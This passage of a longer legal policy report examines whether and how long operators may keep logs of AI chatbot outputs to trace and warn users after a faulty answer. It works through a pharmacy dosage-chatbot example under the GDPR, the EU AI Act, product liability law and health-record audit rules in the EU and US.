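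An operator could probably justify keeping data for longer than an advertiser could, because warning people about dangerous advice is a better reason than selling advertisements. But the ruling makes it hard to defend keeping a log indefinitely, or treating a question about chemotherapy the same as one about parking. Deletion should also be automatic, so that it doesn't depend on an employee remembering to do it, as it did at Digi.

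The 90-day retention period in the example is an assumption. It would have been long enough for the faulty release, whose answers were 40 to 50 days old when the pharmacy found the problem. A real operator would have to base the period on its own record of how long faults take to be found, and shorten it if detection improved.

The pharmacy must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts logging. Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people, and specifically when a controller processes sensitive data on a large scale. The GDPR sets no number for "large scale", but a pharmacy with 200,000 users would be safer to assume that it qualifies. In the assessment, the pharmacy describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out measures to address them. It can reuse much of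 its legitimate-interests assessment. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the pharmacy must consult the data protection authority before logging begins.

The document should cover the log's effect on users' other rights. Fazlioglu, in *EU AI Act*, notes that logs kept for traceability can make it harder for people to exercise their rights to access, correct or erase their data, or to object to its use. If a parent asks the pharmacy for a copy of the data, the relevant entries carry only a code. The team with the linking key will have to help answer such requests, so it can't be kept entirely away from the log.

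### When a user deletes a chat that later proves faulty

Suppose a parent receives a wrong dose and deletes the chat 20 days later, and the pharmacy discovers the fault a few weeks after that. If the delete button also removed the log entry, the pharmacy can trace at most 799 of the 800 affected users, and it won't know that anyone is missing. It can't contact the parent first, though the parent can still come forward with a screenshot.

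Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain situations. The GDPR does not state that pressing a delete button counts as requesting erasure, though most users would expect it to. If the log relies on consent and the parent withdraws it, the pharmacy has to erase the entry unless it has another legal basis. If the log relies on legitimate interests, the pharmacy can argue that it no longer needs the chat history but still needs the entry to send a warning. It would need to have told the parent about this second use from the start.

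If a parent objects, the pharmacy would be in the odd position of insisting on keeping data mainly for the benefit of someone who doesn't want it kept. Adults are entitled to prefer privacy to a warning about their own medicine. The pharmacy has a stronger argument for keeping the data when the patient is a child, because the child didn't make that choice.

Several of the exceptions to the right to erasure in Article 17(3) could apply to an output log. A controller can refuse to erase data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, to serve certain public health interests, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Each exception applies only to the extent that the processing is necessary. If the pharmacy needs the drug and the dose to defend a claim, for instance, that doesn't justify keeping the parent's remarks about the divorce. Courts can separately order an operator to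 preserve chats that users have deleted.

Chatbots differ in how they treat deletion. Christakis found that chats selected for human review can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them, and that safety scores may be kept for seven. At the provider that keeps chats for five years if users allow training, a user's deletion overrides that longer period. The pharmacy could avoid surprising users by offering a choice on the delete screen. By default, it could erase the conversation and keep only the dosage entry until day 90. A second button could delete that entry too, with a plain explanation that the pharmacy would then be unable to warn the user.

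If the operator already knows about the fault when it receives an erasure request, it should call the parent before erasing the entry. A controller must respond to an erasure request without undue delay and normally within a month, which leaves enough time to do both.

A parent preparing a claim may need the wrong answer as evidence just as the pharmacy is due to delete it at the end of the 90 days. Article 18 lets the parent ask for restriction, which means the pharmacy keeps the entry but uses it only with the parent's consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. People can also ask for restriction while a controller checks disputed data or considers an objection. The operator can't use Article 18 on its own initiative to keep the entire log, because storage is itself processing and needs its own justification.

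### Whether the GDPR requires a warning about a wrong output

The GDPR contains no general duty to tell people that an AI system gave them a wrong answer. Three of its rules come close.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the controller must do | Does it cover a wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Personal data are inaccurate for their purpose | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase them | Rarely, and it requires no warning |
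| Passing on corrections, Article 19 | The controller corrects, erases or restricts data at a person's request | Tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Only if the error is in data about a person |
| Breach notice, Article 34 | A security breach is likely to cause a high risk to people | Tell the people whose data are involved | No, unless a security breach caused it |

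The accuracy principle offers the least support for tracing harmed users, although it looks the most promising. It doesn't apply to a statement such as "ibuprofen is safe at this dose", which is not about any particular person. Advice tailored to a named child may be personal data, but the log entry can still be accurate because it correctly records the chatbot's answer. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts. It held that a candidate's answers are personal data, but that the right to correction doesn't let the candidate fix wrong answers afterwards, since the script exists to show what the candidate knew at the time. If the pharmacy copied the wrong dose into the child's medication record, that record would be inaccurate. The principle would then require the pharmacy to correct the record, but not to call the parent.

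Article 19 matters more when an output makes a false claim about someone. It requires the controller to pass corrections to every recipient of the data, and the GDPR's definition of a recipient includes individuals. On a plain reading, if a chatbot told ten users that a man had murdered his sons, and he obtained a correction, the operator would have to tell those ten users. This is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring the kind of remediation that Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case raised.

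Under Article 19, however, an operator with no record of the ten users could say that telling them is impossible. The man can also ask the operator who the recipients were, and the answer would reveal which people had asked a chatbot about him. Some might be journalists or frightened neighbours, so an operator would have good reason to resist naming them.

Article 34 is the only one of the three that clearly requires a controller to contact the people whose data are involved, but it applies only to personal data breaches. These are breaches of security that lead to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. Showing one family's medication list to another would be a breach, but giving a wrong dose from a working, secure system is not. This has the strange result that a pharmacy may have to write to a parent if it leaks their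 question about paracetamol, yet has no duty under the GDPR to tell them if its chatbot recommended a dose that could destroy their child's liver.

Other law may impose such a duty, including professional rules, product safety law and the ordinary law of negligence. But because the GDPR doesn't, the pharmacy can't cite it as the source of a legal obligation to keep a log.

Under Article 11, a controller whose purpose doesn't require it to identify people has no duty to keep or obtain identifying information merely to comply with the GDPR. Such an operator therefore can't justify keeping names by saying it needs them to honour people's rights to see and correct their data. If it can show that it is unable to identify someone, most of that person's rights over the data no longer apply, unless the person supplies enough information to be identified. The GDPR thus allows an operator that has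 decided against tracing to discard identities, while one that wants to trace people needs a reason from outside the GDPR, such as the danger of a wrong dose.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's changes to the AI Act are already in force, but the data part is still a proposal. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament was expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that.

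Parliament may want something different. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled many amendments. noyb graded more than 1,000 of them in its *Ranking* (2026) and found that the parties were proposing opposing changes.

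The proposal that matters most for output logs is a new Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that it would expressly allow controllers to rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Keeping a log of a chatbot's answers could plausibly count as operating it. An earlier version of the provision had been removed from the Council's draft by June, when Denmark complained about the removal in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026).

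Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. Cornelißen expects that controllers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the weighing is part of the legal basis. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the text would make AI companies' interests prevail automatically, and that the safeguards the Council added merely refer to existing duties. In February, the EU's data protection authorities took a milder view of the Commission's original version. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they saw no need for it but asked for more clarity on the balancing test and the right to object if legislators kept it.

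Even on noyb's reading, the pharmacy would gain less than a company that wants training data. Its main obstacle is Article 9. The Council's new exception for sensitive data covers only data that end up in a system incidentally, so a pharmacy that deliberately records the drugs people ask about could not use it. Cornelißen notes that a company that finds sensitive data that entered its system incidentally would have to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.

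The Council also wants to relax the rules on reporting security breaches to the authorities. Controllers would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The rules would still not cover wrong answers from a secure system.

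## What AI laws and regulators say about logging

The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs could supply a legal basis under the GDPR, but the duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and nobody has to comply before December 2027. The required logs concern how the system behaved and may not show who received the outputs.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits or policing. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do.

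The rules for Annex III systems, often called stand-alone systems, were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them that July because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the logging duties to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

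Some older systems may never have to comply. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could run for years without the logs required of newer systems. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

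Most ordinary chatbots, such as those that track parcels, give a clinic's opening hours or handle returns, fall outside these rules. Their main obligation is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, which doesn't require a log. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists this duty among those that apply from 2 August 2026.

The pharmacy chatbot is a borderline case for the high-risk category. Annex III covers some health uses, such as emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance, but not dosage advice. However, software that works out a dose for a particular child may be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk from August 2028. A chatbot that only repeats the printed leaflet probably wouldn't be high-risk. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where to relax requirements, possibly including logging, for products already covered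 by safety rules that give equal protection. The pharmacy therefore can't yet rely on the AI Act to justify its log.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because a user can ask one to rank job applicants even if nobody designed it for that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted those uses. Some of the largest chatbots could therefore come under the logging rules. But the May 2026 text is only a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

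### What a high-risk system has to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is mostly general. According to the European Commission's online edition, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use.

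Article 12's stated aim is traceability of the system's "functioning", which is narrower than finding the people who received faulty outputs. A log of times, software releases and error codes could meet much of the article's requirements without identifying any users. It would show when the pharmacy's faulty release was in use, but not which 800 people received wrong doses.

Some kinds of monitoring need information about individual cases. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hiring system that begins rejecting applicants from one area. To spot this, the employer needs each applicant's area and result, but not a case number that would let it trace the applicant. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a case number.

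The Act gives a detailed list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use, with dates and times
- the database the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This would help an investigator trace someone the system had wrongly matched, because the log holds the image and identifies the database. It would be of little use if the system had failed to recognise a missing child, because the list doesn't require a record of searches that found nothing.

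*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the general rule more strictly. It argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The wording of Article 12 does not clearly require more than the usual records, but the argument matters for remediation. If a caseworker overrode a faulty score, the score may not explain why an applicant lost a benefit, and rerunning the case through the corrected system could give a misleading answer. The drawback is that a log of how people work with the system would also record a good deal about the caseworker.

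A provider may be unable to record everything it needs if its system depends on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a hypothetical hiring system of this kind. They concluded that the hiring system's provider could be unable to gather evidence of compliance if the model's supplier didn't share enough information. For example, if the supplier changed the model without announcing it, the provider's log might show that scores had shifted but not why. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. A provider could use that agreement to require a version number with every output.

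### How data protection law affects the six-month minimum

Under the EU AI Act, providers (*Article 19*) and deployers (*Article 26*) of high-risk AI systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. This applies unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU law on protecting personal data.

The exception is somewhat circular. The AI Act refers the operator to the GDPR, which lets the operator keep personal data for as long as the purpose requires, and complying with another law, such as the AI Act, is a legitimate purpose. The GDPR also sets no shorter period that would obviously replace the six months.

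Most plausibly, an operator must keep the log entries required by the AI Act for at least six months, while the GDPR still limits what personal data they contain, who may see them and how long the operator may keep them after that. datenschutz notizen similarly argues that an operator can cite this minimum to support its case that six months is necessary, but must still consider the particular data. The courts may read the exception differently.

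A more specific rule can require earlier deletion, and Article 26 contains one for police who use a face-matching system to search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, which they can request after they start. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system for that search at once and delete the personal data linked to that use, even if the data is only a day old.

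The six-month minimum doesn't guarantee that people will remain traceable for that long. Suppose the pharmacy deletes its dosage entries after 90 days, and its chatbot then becomes high-risk. The pharmacy would have to keep the entries for at least six months, but it might decide that it no longer needed to identify anyone after day 90 and remove the codes from older entries. The remaining records of releases, drugs and doses might well satisfy both laws. But if the pharmacy discovered a fault on day 120, it could not tell which users had received answers more than 90 days old. To keep the codes for the full six months, it would need to show that they serve a purpose such as investigating risks or warning patients.

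The duty to log also doesn't remove the GDPR's extra restrictions on health data. The 2026 amendments expressly allow companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data once the bias is corrected. They include no similar permission for logs, so the pharmacy would still need one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

### Who has to be told about a fault

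The AI Act requires organisations to report faults, but mainly to each other and to the authorities. Article 20 covers systems that don't comply with the Act, and Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Article 26 adds duties for deployers.

| Who must act | What triggers the duty | Whom they must inform | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, Article 20 | The system does not comply with the Act | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and the provider's authorised representative. If the system presents a risk, also the authorities and any body that certified it | Corrective action must be immediate |
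| Deployer, Article 26 | The system may present a risk even when used as instructed | The provider or distributor, and the authorities | Without undue delay |
| Deployer, Article 26 | A serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| Provider, Article 73 | A serious incident | The authorities | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

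None of these articles requires anyone to notify the person who received a faulty output or was harmed by it. If a provider discovers that its hiring system doesn't comply with the Act because it has been misreading foreign diplomas, the provider has to tell the employers that use the system, but the Act doesn't require those employers to tell the applicants. Even a recall, as the Act defines it, involves getting the system back from deployers or stopping them from using it.

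Some faults wouldn't trigger Article 20, because it depends on whether the system complies with the Act. A system can meet the Act's accuracy requirements and still occasionally be wrong.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to follow a written plan for monitoring how a high-risk system performs after sale. This may help them find faults sooner. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the 2026 amendments kept the monitoring duty but replaced the planned mandatory template with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027. The amended article doesn't require the plan to include a way of finding people affected by a fault, though a provider could add one.

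The reporting rules are mainly meant to help authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes them as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable. An authority can then use the EU's general market surveillance law to order a company to alert end users at risk. However, the company may be able to comply by publishing a warning, and the end user of a hiring system is the recruiter rather than the applicant.

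Legislators postponed part of the Act, but not Article 73. Its starting date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. It probably has little effect yet, because the postponed part contains the rules that define high-risk systems. If the pharmacy's chatbot later becomes high-risk as a medical device, a poisoning would normally be reported under the medical device rules, and Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

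Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports also go to authorities, chiefly the Commission's AI Office.

The AI Office is the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Under the 2026 amendments, it can order the operator of such a system to keep all the data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order could override the operator's deletion schedule and preserve a log long enough for someone to trace a fault, though tracing faults would not be its purpose.

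An organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Under Article 86, someone who has suffered a significant adverse decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. An applicant could uncover a mistake this way, but would have to ask first, and an employer that didn't know about the diploma fault might explain only that the applicant's qualifications had scored poorly.

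The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, comes closer to requiring individual notices. When a company recalls a consumer product or issues a safety warning, it must directly notify every affected consumer it can identify. If it already collects customers' personal data, it must use that data to do so. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are related to products but not high-risk. The regulation defines a product as an "item", so it is unclear whether it covers a stand-alone chatbot. Even if it does, a company without a log could identify fewer people, so it would have fewer to notify.

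### Draft standards for AI logs

Because Article 12 leaves most details open, companies are waiting for technical standards. The main international one is the draft ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a listing from Europe's standards bodies, describes the draft as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. An information model specifies what kinds of entries a log contains and how they relate. Companies are meant to use the standard alongside a risk management system.

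National bodies finished voting on a draft of the AI system logging standard on 11 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June the standard had become a final draft, the last stage before publication, and that a separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, had only just gone out for comment.

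The 2025 listing gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the first logging duties apply. If the Commission cites that version in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. Neither a draft nor an international standard alone creates that presumption. Operators can use the drafts to organise their logs, but they must still decide for themselves whether they need to identify recipients.

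### How product liability rewards keeping logs

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives companies a financial reason to keep logs. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

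That could be very hard for a chatbot user without the company's records. The directive therefore allows a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider other people's interests, including their interest in confidentiality. The court can also require the defendant to compile a document from data it already holds. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the defendant can try to rebut this.

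Suppose the pharmacy sells its chatbot under its own name, which makes it the manufacturer under the directive. A parent sues, claiming that the chatbot recommended 10 millilitres of a medicine instead of five, and produces a screenshot and a hospital record. The outcome could depend heavily on the log:

- If the entry shows five millilitres, the pharmacy has good evidence that the screenshot is wrong or that the parent misread the answer.
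- If it shows 10, the pharmacy will probably lose, but it can search for the same mistake in other answers before more children are hurt.
- If the pharmacy has the entry and refuses to disclose it, the court will presume a defect.
- If the pharmacy deleted the entry on day 90 under its normal schedule, it has nothing to disclose. The presumption for withholding evidence probably wouldn't apply, but the pharmacy would have nothing to set against the screenshot.

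The directive thus penalizes hiding a log more clearly than never keeping one. Two other rules add risk for an operator who records nothing to avoid creating evidence for the claimant. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. It can also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's preamble specifically includes products that lack a legally required ability to log their operation. Once Article 12 applies, a defendant whose high-risk system can't keep logs could therefore be at a disadvantage in court. Ordinary chatbots are not subject to that logging requirement.

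If another company supplies the chatbot under its own name, the parent would sue that company, but the pharmacy might hold the log. The directive's disclosure rule applies to the parties to the case, so the supplier's contract should give it access to the log entries it needs for its defence.

People can bring claims long after a log has been deleted. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The manufacturer's liability normally lasts 10 years from when it put the product on the market, or up to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The GDPR makes it hard to keep every log entry that long, but the pharmacy could more easily justify keeping particular entries once someone had complained or it had found a fault.

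The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Someone who wrongly loses a job opportunity can't claim compensation under it, so it gives companies no reason to log hiring decisions.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers bad advice. In 2021, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such. A pharmacy could compare its chatbot's answer to the column, but the claimant could reply that the defect was in the software that generated the answer. The claimant seems to have the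 better argument, because the new directive expressly treats software as a product.

### What data protection authorities recommend

Data protection authorities rarely specify how long an operator should keep AI outputs. The retention periods they give are mostly for audit trails, which show who did what to which data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued a recommendation on these records in 2021, and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sets binding minimum retention periods for them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals more directly with AI decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) have published guidance on generative AI. China's internet regulator has made a rule about the recipients of some AI content.

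| Authority | What the organisation records | How long it keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL | Who created, viewed, changed or deleted personal data | Six months to one year, or up to three years if justified |
| South Korean commission | Staff access to systems holding personal data | At least one year, or two for large or sensitive systems |
| ICO | AI decisions about individuals, and any challenge to them | No fixed period |
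| EDPS and EDPB | Personal data processed by generative AI | No fixed period |
| Chinese regulator | Users who receive AI content without a visible label | At least six months |

The CNIL and South Korean retention periods are useful for the record of which staff opened an output log, rather than for the log itself. If a pharmacy employee looked up a neighbour's questions 14 months ago, an audit trail kept for the CNIL's usual maximum of one year would no longer show it. The South Korean rule would require the pharmacy to keep that evidence for two years, the period it sets for systems that hold sensitive data or data on at least 50,000 people. The CNIL's more recent AI guidance, completed in July 2025, deals mainly with developing AI systems, so it gives operators little help with conversations after launch.

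The records recommended in the ICO's AI guidance are closer to what remediation requires. The ICO tells organisations to record every decision an AI system makes, and to note whether the person asked for human review or contested the decision and whether the organisation changed it. It also tells them to consider changing the system if many people successfully challenge similar decisions. An organisation could use the same records to look for people who received similar decisions but never complained. The ICO put the guidance under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

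The EDPS, which revised its generative AI guidance in October 2025, points out that a traceable record of how an organisation processes personal data can help people exercise their rights. Isabel Barberá's April 2025 report for the EDPB on large language models treats unlimited storage of personal data as a privacy risk. The two positions are compatible, but they leave the operator to decide how many days to keep logs and to justify that choice.

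China's rule comes closest of these to requiring a log of each user's outputs. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put visible labels on many kinds of generated content. A service can give a user an unlabelled version if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. These logs could help the service warn the recipient about a mistake, but the rule is meant to hold people accountable for spreading unlabelled content.

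### Record-keeping duties in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires operators to log AI outputs. Some older rules cover particular kinds of decisions, whether a person or an AI system makes them. For example, federal credit rules require lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. A lender that discovers a scoring fault a year later should still have the files to identify the people it wrongly refused.

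Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including applicants' information and the system's results, for at least four years. An employer that found a fault after three years could therefore still trace the rejected applicants, whereas an EU employer that kept its logs for only the AI Act's minimum period would have deleted them long before.

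From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also give people the right to ask a business how it used automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as one on housing or a job, and what the outcome was. A business that hasn't recorded the outcome will struggle to answer. None of these US rules would help a parent who received wrong dosage advice from a chatbot, because they cover decisions that organisations make about people, not advice that people ask for.

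## What health-record audit trails require and teach

Hospitals have long kept logs to protect patients' privacy. They can't restrict each file to one or two doctors, because a night-shift doctor who has never met the patient may need it at once. Many therefore let a wide range of staff open files and rely on an audit trail to show who did. The trail discourages staff from opening files out of curiosity, and it gives patients evidence if someone does so anyway.

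### The nurse who couldn't prove who had read her file

*I v. Finland*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2008, concerns a nurse who lacked that evidence. She worked in a public hospital's eye clinic from 1989 to 1994 and was a patient in the hospital's infectious diseases clinic because she had HIV. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis. At that time all hospital staff could open the patient register, which included diagnoses. After she confided in her doctor that summer, the hospital restricted each patient's records to staff of the clinic treating that patient and registered her under a false name.

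In 1996 she asked the regional authorities to find out who had read her file. The hospital's head of archives replied that it was impossible to tell. The system showed only the five most recent consultations, by department rather than by person, and deleted even those once the file went back to the archives. She hired a private detective and sued, but lost. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had read the file unlawfully. It ordered her to pay more than €5,000 of the other side's legal costs.

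The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for her private life. The Finnish courts had required her to prove a leak while overlooking the poor record-keeping that left her without proof. The Court awarded her €8,000 for distress and also awarded legal costs. It awarded nothing for lost work or for a loss on selling her home, because it saw too weak a link between those losses and the violation.

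The judgment doesn't create a general duty to log. The Court thought that either a log of everyone who opened the file or tighter limits on access would have helped the applicant, but it found decisive that the hospital had not complied with a Finnish law on securing personal files. The Court also wanted protection that would "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place", which a log can't provide because it only reveals access afterwards.

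An AI operator could easily repeat the hospital's mistakes. A limit of five entries erases evidence soonest from the files opened most often. A chatbot that stored only each user's last five answers would lose the record of a wrong dose as soon as the parent asked five more questions. Recording departments instead of people is like recording which pharmacy branch a customer uses but not which customer received the answer. The hospital changed its system in March 1998 so that it could identify anyone who had opened a file, but this came about six years too late to help the nurse.

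### What a person may learn from an access log

An access log contains data about the employee who opened a file as well as the person the file describes. The EU's Court of Justice weighed their interests in *Pankki S* (2023). A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that, in late 2013, colleagues had looked at his customer data. In May 2018, after he had lost his job there, he asked the bank who had looked, when and why. The bank refused to name the employees, but explained that its internal auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest because someone who owed money to one of his clients shared his surname.

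The Court held that the GDPR entitles people to know the dates and purposes of such consultations, but not normally the names of employees who were following their employer's instructions. A person can get the names only if they are essential for exercising their GDPR rights, and even then the employees' rights must be taken into account. Outside recipients have less protection, because the Court had held earlier the same year that people can usually learn the identities of those to whom a company has disclosed their data.

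If the Finnish nurse's colleagues read her file out of curiosity, they weren't following instructions, so a patient in her position today would have a good argument for getting their names. A chatbot user could also ask when and why the company's staff had read a conversation, though usually not which employee had read it. But *Pankki S* only covers what people can learn from an existing log and doesn't require anyone to keep one.

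### The European Health Data Space

The EU has since gone further for health records with *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which sets up the European Health Data Space, a common framework for using and sharing electronic health data. The regulation's preamble says patients should be able to see who opened which of their data and when, and to turn on automatic notifications.

Article 9, which the consultancy Ringholm reproduces in *Right to obtain information on accessing data*, gives patients a right to information about access to their data. They must get it free of charge and without delay, and it must stay available for at least three years after each access, six times the AI Act's minimum for logs. Countries can restrict the right in exceptional circumstances, such as when there is evidence that disclosure would endanger a health professional.

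The nurse might have learned of an intrusion the same day if the system had sent automatic notifications. Keeping access details for only three years could have been too short without them. She complained in November 1996, more than four years after she first became suspicious, so the details of any access in early 1992 might already have been gone.

The wording of Article 9 also leaves gaps. It requires information on "the healthcare provider or other individuals" who accessed the data, so a hospital might argue that naming itself is enough. That would have been useless to the nurse, who already knew which hospital it was. The right also covers only access through a "health professional access service", the official channel that lets professionals reach patients' records. If a colleague opened a file directly in the hospital's own system, the patient might not have a right under Article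 9 to know, though *Pankki S* would still help.

The regulation separately requires makers of electronic record systems to include a standard logging component that records who accessed the data, which categories they accessed, when they accessed them and where the data came from. The patient's right and the logging requirements apply from 26 March 2029 for patient summaries, prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines, and from 26 March 2031 for medical images, test results and discharge reports.

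### Audit rules in American health care

In the United States, the main rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). They apply to health insurers, most hospitals, doctors and pharmacies, and companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA generally does not cover a chatbot that a technology company offers directly to the public, even if people ask it about their illnesses.

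HIPAA's Security Rule requires these organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems containing electronic patient data (the audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b)). Another provision requires them to review their logs regularly. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle a case involving the login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's office. Someone had used it every day for a year, affecting 80,000 people, without the hospital group noticing. Memorial had identified the risk in its own assessments for years but hadn't regularly reviewed its records of system activity.

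The Security Rule doesn't clearly specify how long to keep the logs. Section 164.316 requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, and compliance advisers disagree about whether that includes the log entries:

- Those who think it does point out that the section covers written records of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. A log is a record of activity.
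- Those who think it doesn't reply that the audit controls standard requires a mechanism for recording activity, without calling the entries documentation. On this view, the six years apply to written policies and reports of log reviews.

The second reading fits the text slightly better. But the government has six years to seek penalties for a violation, so a hospital that deletes its logs after one year could have no defence against a case brought in the fifth. Many hospitals would be wise to keep their logs for six years whichever reading is right.

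HIPAA also gives patients a right to an accounting of disclosures, under section 164.528. This lists the organisation's disclosures of their information over the past six years, with the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and usually the purpose. The list is often short because it omits disclosures for treatment, payment and the organisation's own operations, as well as those the patient authorised. A patient might find a report to a public health agency on the list, but not the hundreds of messages the hospital sent to laboratories and insurers.

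The accounting wouldn't have helped the Finnish nurse either. HIPAA defines a disclosure as a release of information outside the organisation, so the accounting would not list a colleague who read her file. Separate rules on breaches would normally require an American hospital to notify her, but only if it discovered the snooping.

Congress tried to widen the accounting of disclosures in 2009 by requiring it to include disclosures made through electronic records for treatment, payment and operations. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to implement this and to add a report naming everyone who had opened a patient's electronic record. Health care organisations objected to the burden, and HHS never finalised the proposal.

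The rewrite of the Security Rule that HHS published in January 2025 is still a proposal, though some web pages wrongly describe it as final. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), from a trade group for makers of electronic health record software, reports a delay until at least July 2027. The proposal would move encryption to section 164.312(b), where the audit controls are now, so readers of that section should check which version they have.

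HHS did finalise changes to a different set of HIPAA rules, the Privacy Rule, in November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that organisations will have 15 days instead of 30 to give patients their records, with one possible extension. The change probably won't help patients find out who read their records, because the right of access covers records used to make decisions about patients, and audit logs generally aren't among them.

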